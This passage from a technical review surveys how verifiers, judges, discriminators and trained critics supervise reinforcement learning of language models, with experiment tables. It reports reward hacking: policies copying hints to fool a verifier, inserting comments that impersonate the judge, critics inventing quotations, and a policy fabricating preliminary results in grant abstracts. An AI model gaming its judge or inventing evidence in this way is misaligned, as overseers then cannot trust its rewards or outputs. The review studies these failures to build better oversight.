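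A similar argument shows that no repair can be guaranteed. If the labels were swapped, so that the accepted errors became right answers and the right answers became errors, the record would stay the same. But any update that suppresses errors under one labelling would suppress right answers under the other. A KL penalty has the same problem, because it limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether the direction is harmful.

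These results assume that the verifier is the only source of information about which answers are correct, so any answer it accepts might be right or wrong. Real monitors often have other information. A model that can subtract times can work out that a journey from 9:40 to 13:15 does not take 4 hours 35 minutes, which rules out the case in which that answer is right. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a stronger judge that rereads the answers, though it does apply to reward curves, gradient statistics and any number of repeated verdicts from the same verifier.

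### Correcting training with audits

Audits supply the missing information. Instead of using them to penalize exploits, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses them to correct the weight update directly, in three steps:

- From the audited errors, estimate the change in the weights that would make accepted errors more common. If the developer audits a quarter of accepted answers, each error found counts four times.
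- Remove the part of this change that would also alter the overall acceptance rate.
- Add a step in the opposite direction to the ordinary GRPO update.

Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if the correction reduces the rate of accepted wrong answers without changing the overall acceptance rate, it must raise the rate of accepted right answers by the same amount.

The researchers tested this on a 500-million-parameter policy that had to replace each of six digits with two digits, following a given rule. The verifier checked only the last two of the resulting twelve digits. Every prompt also contained a hint with those two digits right and the first ten wrong, so the policy could easily exploit the verifier by copying the hint. Each run used 320 answers, and all runs in the comparison below started from the same policy.

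| Training | Average audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, auditing every accepted answer | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, auditing one in four | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without the second step of the correction, final accuracy was about the same, but early progress was slower. Auditing one in four accepted answers was enough here, whereas the earlier calculation for penalties inside GRPO required auditing more than half. The lower rate was enough because the correction acts outside GRPO's normalization and the researchers made it at least as large as the ordinary update.

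The task was favourable to audits because it had one obvious exploit, the audits were never wrong, and any accepted answer could be audited. A policy with hundreds of different exploits would probably need many more audits, because each audit reveals only errors that have already appeared. Audits at this rate also take a lot of compute. If each took a thousand times as much as an ordinary verdict, auditing 72 of 320 answers would multiply the average judging compute by about 226.

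Egashira and colleagues tested another way to limit correct verdicts, by using the exact verifier on only some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Choosing what to audit can reduce the number of audits needed. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training, and the share that passed the original tests but failed the larger set predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false reward. *Checking the Checkers* also describes training in which the policy's own majority answer replaced the answer key. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the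 developers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Extra compute therefore helps a judge only if it brings new information about correctness. In the digit task, checking the last two digits a thousand times would have given the same verdict each time, and the policy would still have ended at about 2% correct. Checking all twelve digits once would have taken about six times the original effort and rejected every wrong answer.

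## What generative adversarial networks show about judge and policy capacity

Audits give a judge new information about correctness, but each one takes a lot of compute. Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make images supplies new information at every step. One neural network, the generator, makes the images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator corresponds to the policy and the discriminator to a judge whose weights aren't frozen, so GAN research is evidence about how capable such a judge has to be.

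### How the two networks train each other

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Each round of training has two parts. First, the generator turns random numbers into a batch of images, and the discriminator gives each of these, and each of an equal number of real images, a probability D of being real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase

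average of ln D over real images + average of ln(1 − D) over generated images

Then the generator makes another batch, and training adjusts its weights to lower the second term, using gradients passed back through the discriminator.

For any image x, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where the two p's are the image's densities among real and generated images. An image three times as common among real images gets 0.75, so the generator gains by making more like it. The pressure disappears only when the two distributions match and D is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator gets there if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small generator update.

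In the experiments in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow et al. (2014) gave each network one update per round. Training the discriminator to completion every round would have taken too much compute, and with a finite set of training images it would have overfitted. They also warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may start turning many different inputs into the same image. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) explain in *Wasserstein GAN* that this happens because the best generator against a fixed discriminator makes only the images that the discriminator scores highest.

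### When the discriminator is too small

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a discriminator with only p parameters can enforce. Take m random samples from the real distribution, and imagine a generator that produces only those m images, over and over. If

m ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), no discriminator of that size can raise its training objective more than ε above the value for random guessing. Δ limits the size of the terms in the objective, L and L_φ limit how sharply the discriminator's output and the objective can change, and c is an unspecified constant. For a fixed ε, a generator can therefore fool the discriminator with on the order of p log p images.

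The proof relies on the number of meaningfully different discriminators being finite, which holds because nearly identical weights give nearly identical outputs. If a sample is large enough, none of these discriminators can distinguish it from the full distribution.

With all constants set to 1, a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1 gives about 1.6 billion images, which is very few compared with all possible photographs of faces. Doubling the discriminator's size slightly more than doubles the number.

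The bound covers every setting of the discriminator's weights, including the best one, so neither longer training nor more real photographs can expose this generator. To rule out a generator limited to N images, the discriminator needs at least on the order of N/log N parameters. The number of generator updates doesn't appear in the bound, which suggests that the capacity needed by a judge that keeps learning depends on how much detail it has to enforce, not on how long the policy trains. But this parameter count is only a necessary condition, and a discriminator that meets it could still miss the failure.

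*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests whether real generators have this flaw. The test uses the birthday paradox, in which two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possibilities. Similarly, if a batch of s generated images often contains a near-duplicate, the generator probably makes only about s² distinct images.

A standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of faces produced duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 images. That implies it could generate at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. The generator had not simply memorized photographs, since the closest training images looked different. Another GAN, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, produced a duplicate within 50 images of cars, which suggests it could generate about 2,500 distinct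 ones.

Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator, keeping everything else fixed. Diversity grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off, perhaps because they made the network wider but not deeper. They call this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the theory.

### When the discriminator is too good

A discriminator can also be too good for the generator to learn from. The generator learns from the slope of ln(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator gives that a sample is real. The size of this slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before conversion to a probability) is D. If the discriminator gives a fake a probability of 0.5, the slope is 0.5. If it gives 0.001, the slope is 500 times smaller, and the generator gets almost no indication of how to improve.

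Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that this is the normal outcome of training a discriminator well. Real photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and generated images occupy another. Two such thin sets hardly ever overlap much, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is flat around nearly every image. If the actual discriminator is within ε of the perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than

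M·ε/(1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generator's images respond to its weights. Improving the discriminator from ε = 0.5 to ε = 0.01 cuts this limit from M to about 0.01·M.

Arjovsky and Bottou froze a generator after 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator with 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested an alternative objective for the generator, raising ln D, which gives a strong gradient when the discriminator is confident. Arjovsky and Bottou found that these updates become very unstable as the discriminator improves.

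### How practice balanced the two

*Wasserstein GAN* replaces the discriminator with a "critic" that gives a score instead of a probability, and limits how steeply the score can change between similar images. This keeps the score from jumping from one extreme to the other and going flat. If the real data lie on one vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line, the original GAN objective has the same value at every distance until the lines coincide, whereas the critic's objective improves steadily as they get closer. A better critic therefore gives the generator more reliable gradients, and Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update.

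Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, give the discriminator and generator separate learning rates. They prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if the generator's rate shrinks fast enough relative to the discriminator's. The discriminator then has time to learn each new pattern before the generator uses it. The proof assumes that the discriminator would converge if the generator were fixed, and it excludes some common kinds of network.

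Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained BigGAN, a large image generator, with two discriminator updates per generator update (*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*). Training still collapsed eventually. A strong penalty on the discriminator's gradients prevented collapse but lowered a standard quality score by 45%, and the weakest penalty that prevented it lowered the score by 20%. They got better images by letting training collapse and using a copy of the generator saved just before the collapse.

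The discriminator didn't need to be much larger than the generator. For small images, BigGAN's discriminator had 88 million parameters and its generator had 70 million, and in a deeper version the discriminator was smaller than the generator. The extra discriminator updates count as training, so they don't change the judge budget b. GAN practice therefore supports training a judge more as the policy changes, but it isn't evidence that the compute used to score each answer must keep growing.

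### Strict verdicts and lost signal

GRPO uses only a judge's scores, not their gradient, so a flat gradient doesn't affect it. It gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same score, which is its counterpart to the vanishing gradient.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to each mathematics problem. A lenient judge checks only the final result, which is right in 30% of answers. A strict judge also requires flawless working, which only 2% of answers have. If a share p of answers passes, all eight verdicts agree with probability

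p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is about 6% for the lenient judge and 85% for the strict one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compared the formula with a simplified training run that used groups of eight, and the two matched almost exactly. In text-based household tasks, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of a training batch carried no signal. The update averages over the whole batch, so the answers without signal also shrink it by about 40%.

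*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies, one of which is to discard such groups and draw new ones. To get one useful group, the strict judge would have to score about 54 answers on average and the lenient judge about 8.5. The strict judge would therefore give more than six times as many verdicts, and each verdict may also take more compute.

Under the strict judge, 93% of the remaining useful groups contain exactly one accepted answer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that an accepted answer gets a weight of √(rejected/accepted), which is √7 or about 2.6 in these groups, even if the policy reached it by luck. A wrong answer that the judge accepted would get the same weight, so a single mistake by the judge can determine everything the policy learns from that problem.

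These losses come from the judge's strictness, not its accuracy. If a judge becomes more accurate by rejecting wrong answers it used to accept, some groups stop providing a training signal, but that signal was rewarding wrong answers. The loss that matters is credit for partial progress, because a strict judge gives a solution with the right method and one slip the same score as a blank answer. A judge can be lenient while the policy is weak and become stricter as the policy improves, using the same compute per answer throughout.

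Graded scores avoid most ties, but they have to separate the answers this particular policy gives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training slow if its scores vary too little, and that the same reward model can suit one policy but not another. GRPO hides this problem by dividing by the standard deviation, which magnifies even tiny differences between scores, so the policy may learn from noise.

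### A language-model judge that trains with the policy

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) applies the GAN idea to reasoning models in a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The policy reasons and then answers. The judge, a separate language model, takes the question and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single token for "reference" or "generated". GRPO trains the policy, using the judge's probability for "reference" as the only reward. Meanwhile, the judge trains on the reference answers and the policy's latest answers.

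To keep the judge from getting too far ahead, training skips its updates for a while when its recent accuracy at telling the two apart exceeds a threshold (90% in one task and 75% in the others).

Three of the tasks had answer keys, which Bou and colleagues used to measure results but not to train with RAL. In Countdown-Code, the policy must complete a program with an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. In the chemistry task, it must work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

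| Task and policy size | Answer key as reward | RAL, judge the size of the policy | RAL, larger judge | Direct imitation of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.945 |

(The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, with 0.2 for a readable program that fails. The others are accuracies.)

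With a large enough judge, RAL did about as well as training with the answer key on the first two tasks and better on the third, chemistry. Bou and colleagues think the judge's graded scores may explain the chemistry result, because the policy started out weak there and yes/no rewards often gave every answer in a group the same score. But direct imitation of the reference answers beat every other method on that task, so a developer who had those answers wouldn't have needed a judge.

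Judge size mattered most in Countdown-Code. Smaller judges levelled off or made the policy worse even though they trained throughout, so regular updates didn't make up for too little capacity. The 14B judge came close to the answer key, and the 32B judge, about 19 times the size of the policy, passed it by step 4,000. Larger judges' scores also more closely tracked how far a wrong answer was from the target, which may be why they helped even though the gate held all the judges back.

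Longer training also helped. In multiplication, the 1.7B and 4B judges nearly matched the answer key after 2,000 steps and matched it by 3,000. None of these runs increased the judge's size or let it reason, so its compute per token read stayed the same. But RAL trained for longer than the runs it was compared with, and the table gives each method's best checkpoint on the held-out questions. A developer without an answer key couldn't choose that checkpoint, and reporting only the best one hides any later decline.

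Two of the judges also got more than reference answers. The multiplication judge's prompt described a reference as an exact product, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the rules for a valid solution. These judges could therefore partly check an answer instead of inferring from examples what made it good.

### Where the comparison with judges breaks down

Most judges in reinforcement learning are frozen, so they lack the feature that makes a GAN work. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues trained policies to write abstracts of research papers, using only biomedical abstracts as references. One judge, a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, saw a real abstract next to each generated one and knew the field. The reward it gave rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, much as *Wasserstein GAN* would predict for a fixed discriminator. With a 14B judge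 that trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity recovered after an early dip. Freezing wasn't the only difference between the judges, since Haiku gave only yes/no rewards, but the frozen-judge experiments described earlier also make this kind of failure unsurprising.

A discriminator also learns from real examples, and these can run short. BigGAN's discriminator recognized over 98% of its training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of real photographs it had not trained on, about the same as guessing. Brock and colleagues consider this acceptable because the discriminator's job is to guide the generator, not to generalize. Training was much more stable on a dataset of 292 million images. The abstract-writing policy was trained on 128 prompts a step for 2,000 steps, which went through its 5,000 references about 51 times. New kinds of task,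 such as research that nobody has yet done well, may have no references.

Even a perfect discriminator rewards resemblance to the references rather than quality. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, while the policy is always right, and the two sets are otherwise indistinguishable. The formula for the best discriminator gives a right answer a score of 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, and a wrong answer a score of 1. If the policy then makes a mistake, training reinforces the mistake until the policy is wrong as often as the references. Under this kind of reward, a judge with more capacity makes the policy match the references more exactly, and the policy can't stay better than they are.

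The last experiment used a 235B judge to train a 32B policy to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles alone. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick out the generated one. Five language models chose wrongly 35% of the time on average when the trained policy had written the abstract, and at most 4% of the time when the untrained policy or a leading commercial model had. Biomedical researchers chose wrongly 55% of the time for the trained policy and 44% for the untrained one, a modest difference given an uncertainty of about 9 points.

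The abstracts were convincing partly because they included invented evidence. One described preliminary experiments in mice in which the proposed kidney treatment had outperformed a leading drug candidate, although the policy had no results to report. Real grant abstracts often cite preliminary findings, so judging abstracts by their resemblance to real ones favours such claims whether or not they are true. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the policy and the judge real research results, so that the judge could compare an abstract's claims with the evidence.

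## Experiments in which a critic helps a weak judge

A developer can also leave the judge frozen and train a critic that argues against each answer before the judge decides. The judge's compute per answer hardly changes, while the critic can improve along with the policy. This is the simplest form of debate, and experiments can test whether training finds the good strategies whose existence the theorems guarantee.

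### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

The policy plays two roles under different prompts. As solver, it reasons in private and then writes a solution. As critic, it reads the problem and solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. For each problem, the training program picks one of the two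 turns at random, samples several versions of it, and updates the policy on that turn alone.

The researchers used the answer key only for measurement. They tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 24 of the wrong ones, its share of correct verdicts falls from 87% to 69%, but its MCC falls to 0.14.

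Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily, and the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then dropped. With a critic, the MCC stayed steady for much longer, and accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

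Two points of accuracy is a small gain, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and had a single run with the answer key. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The absence of a later decline matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't pick the best checkpoint.

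Part of that stability could come from weaker optimization. Debate training was unstable at the normal learning rate, so the researchers cut it to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the solver had been optimized much less than the policy trained alone. A run without a critic at the reduced rate would have made the comparison cleaner. Two observations suggest that weaker optimization isn't the whole explanation. The solver reached a higher peak than the policy trained alone, whereas a policy that only moved more slowly along the same path should reach the same peak. And when the researchers matched solvers and critics from neighbouring checkpoints, both roles seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, yet accuracy didn't fall after that.

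### A judge that writes less and less

In the run without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Over the run, the judge's visible evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

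So a frozen judge doesn't necessarily use a fixed amount of compute, because the text it reads influences how much it writes, and training controls that text. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens and three words take four tokens, then by the earlier formula for b, its operations per vote fall from 5,000 tokens' worth to 1,670. This leaves out any hidden reasoning, which may have changed differently. It is uncertain why the evaluations got shorter. A solution that already contains a confident verdict may leave the judge with less to work out. Shorter evaluations may also score wrong answers higher, in which case training would favour whatever shortens the evaluations.

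A limit on reasoning tokens only sets a maximum, so an experiment on judge budgets needs to record how many tokens the judge used. The average length of its evaluations could also serve as a warning sign that requires no answer key, but it would give false alarms. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a weaker judge gave shorter responses under every protocol, including the one in which accuracy held up best.

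They also found signs that a judge's weaknesses carry over easily from one problem to the next. The gap between training reward and held-out reward was much larger with rewards from the answer key than with rewards from the judge, and training on a fifth of the problems widened it further. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific. By contrast, each flaw in MBPP's programming tests affected only one task.

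### Extra rounds in place of judge reasoning

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate can replace the judge's own reasoning. They weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. They compared three protocols, in which the judge saw a solution alone, a solution with a critique, or a solution with a critique and the solver's rebuttal.

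The policy hacked the weakened judge very quickly when the judge saw only the solution. Adding a critique slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with one critique. Its MCC also fell at a similar rate, although it started lower. Preliminary runs showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal for the standard judge.

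This is the most direct evidence that a policy's compute can substitute for a judge's, because the extra round replaced most of the judge's reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The transcripts are less reassuring, because the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver responded with its own accusations in bold capitals. Accuracy improved anyway, perhaps because the exchange drew the judge's attention back to the mathematical details.

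### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic also trains against a frozen judge, so it too can learn to exploit the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in such runs, possibly because when the critic nearly always wins, every solution scores close to zero and the solver has almost nothing to learn from. They think a critic will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict it. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

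Even with the limit, the critic followed its instructions less as training went on. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and instead pointed to skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem. The researchers accept this up to a point because they discard the critic after training and deploy only the solver.

Concurrent work discussed by Kenton and colleagues found worse exploitation. It used easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic, and, in its main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree in the first and attack in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy still kept rising,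 and it ended between the accuracy reached by training with the judge alone and that reached by training with the answer key.

These two findings are compatible if the solver's training compares answers within a group, since lowering every score equally then has no effect. The solver still learns to be right as long as correct solutions withstand the attack somewhat more often than wrong ones. So a drop in the judge's accuracy doesn't always mean the policy is getting worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the difficulty of the problems, since the other study's policy could already solve most of its problems at the start and had less to learn.

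Two simpler remedies did not help. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than having it score one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps caused accuracy to peak lower and then fall faster.

A critic trained on incorrect feedback may learn nothing useful, and small models may not learn to debate at all. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover–estimator debate, and the provers hardly changed from their starting policies.

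### When a critique improves a verdict

Wang found that policies hack more accurate judges less deeply, so a critique should help in training if it makes the judge more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when critiques improve a judge's accuracy, without training any models. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle and argued for it. A second copy of that model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge saw only the solver's solution and argument.

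The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. "Checked" is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what it had read.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
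| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

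According to Elasky and colleagues, a critique helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The generator–verifier gap didn't predict whether critiques helped, since the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including the two where its critiques were useless.

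In the last two rows, the gpt-oss judge checked much less on its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Adding a critic can therefore also reduce the judge's scrutiny, which the critic is supposed to support, even before anyone trains the critic to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues had a related problem when they trained critics on true labels. A critic learned fairly well when it only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognize errors, but the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway for that ability to have much effect.

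Extra speeches without independent criticism don't help much. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent solvers, each arguing for its own solution, and found no significant gain for the first Qwen pairing and a loss for the second. They didn't test a judge with a larger reasoning budget, so these results don't show how that compares with adding a critic. A single critique also produced almost all the benefit of a longer debate. The weakened judge in the training experiments gained from a rebuttal, but in those experiments the solver and the critic were both learning to persuade it.

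In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides of little-known scientific and technical questions. Human judges went from 41% correct before the debate to 58% after it. Results for language-model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Increasing the size of a panel of language-model judges from three to seven did not improve its accuracy. Assigning sides makes this a harsher test than the other experiments, because one debater always has to defend a falsehood.

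### A critic that points and a program that checks

If the judge is weak, a developer can let the critic choose what to check and have something more reliable check it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for texts that contain many separate claims. An answer is correct only if all its claims are, so checking the weakest claim gives the same verdict as checking every one. The critic names a claim that is probably wrong, and an external validator tests it. If the claim fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results. The validator ignores rhetoric, so the critic gains nothing from using capital letters or writing a longer critique.

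One task was to write short biographies, with a validator called FactScore that compares claims with Wikipedia. The main comparison was with a method that extracts and checks every fact. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Training | Right facts | Wrong facts | Share right | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
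| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic picks the facts | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7 and left the policy slightly more accurate. For four-sentence biographies, the factor was 4.4. The reduction grows with length because the critic proposes four claims per biography regardless of length, while an exhaustive check has to cover every claim. FactScore also produced the final measurements, so this comparison can't reveal FactScore's own errors.

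In programming, the critic proposes a test case that the policy's program may fail. Wu and colleagues ran 192,000 tests in training, compared with 7.86 million for a method with a fixed set of tests, and got a slightly higher average score on standard benchmarks (56.6 against 55.9 with the stronger starting model). Most of that 41-fold reduction comes from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and the reduction per problem is about 3.7-fold. Program tests take little compute, so the main benefit is that the critic can look for cases missing from any fixed set.

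The validator has to be reliable. When the researchers replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained policy.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic, and the policy learned to evade it. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In biographies by a smaller policy, training with the frozen critic reduced the number of right facts per biography from 19.6 to 17.8, while training with a learning critic raised it to 21.6. The percentage of facts that were right was slightly higher with the frozen critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%) because the policy wrote less. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with frozen critics likewise did no better than runs without a critic.

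The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to imitate debate training and got a different result. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then selected the solutions that scored best against either typical critiques or the most damaging ones. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critique prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques gave essentially no further improvement.

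Different amounts of optimization pressure probably explain the disagreement. Best-of-10 moves a policy by only about 1.4 nats and, unlike many rounds of reinforcement learning, can't teach it a new way to avoid the objections a critic raises most often. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimizing the critic might help only when the solver is optimized harder.

The paper also tested whether debate helps simply because it uses more tokens. Solvers given as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used did worse than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on formal proofs. When finding a solution is the hard part, extra compute may be more useful for solving than for criticism.

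### Where the extra compute goes

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something else counters that optimization. If so, a critic could keep b\* finite without enlarging the judge. Their runs are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they used only one judge at two strengths and one size of policy.

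In debate, examining an answer can take as much compute as writing it, because the critic was as large as the policy and its private reasoning had no length limit. Training the critic also took half of each batch. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, generating the solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question and judging them cost about $3, but that ratio is extreme because the judge wrote only one token.

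Growing the critic along with the policy is easier to sustain than growing the judge's budget. If the policy becomes ten times larger, so does the critic, and scrutiny takes roughly the same share of total compute. If the same policy trains for longer, the critic trains for longer too, but it need not use more compute per answer, whereas a judge whose budget follows a power law must.

The critic's task gets harder as the policy improves. Suppose a biography has 30 facts, 10 of them wrong. A critic that picks one at random exposes an error a third of the time. If only one fact is wrong, the critic finds it one time in 30, and the policy gets full reward for a flawed biography the other 29 times. If c is the chance that the critic finds an error in a flawed answer, the false-positive rate is 1 − c, even with a perfect validator. Keeping c high as errors become rarer and subtler requires a more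 capable critic, longer reasoning or more attempts per answer. The experiments show that joint training can provide some of that improvement, but they don't measure how much compute the critic needs as the remaining errors become harder to find.

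## What judging costs in reinforcement learning, and why budgets stay small

In a GRPO step, judging comes between generating the answers and updating the policy. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so training can't use any of them until the judge has scored them all. In a group of sixteen, one slow verdict can delay the other fifteen answers, and if the system updates once per batch, that verdict delays the whole batch.

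How long the judge takes depends on how much it writes. A language model can read its whole input at once, but it has to write one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. A judge that reads 1,500 tokens and answers "yes" or "no" needs one pass through its network. If it first reasons for 1,000 tokens, it needs about a thousand more passes.

### An illustrative bill

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes a 1,000-token answer, and a judge of the same size reads its instructions, the question and the answer, which total 1,500 tokens. Generating the answer and training the policy on it takes 6.4 × 10¹³ operations without a reference model, by the operation counts used earlier.

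| What the judge does | Judge's operations | Judging's share of compute | Share if the policy also reasons for 9,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a one-token verdict | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 27% | 4% |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 38% | 6% |
| Casts eight such votes after a single reading | 15.2 × 10¹³ | 70% | 19% |

The last column assumes that the judge doesn't see the policy's reasoning. NVIDIA trained one of its open models this way, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). When a policy reasons at length, judging seems to take little compute by comparison, even though each answer gets as much scrutiny as before.

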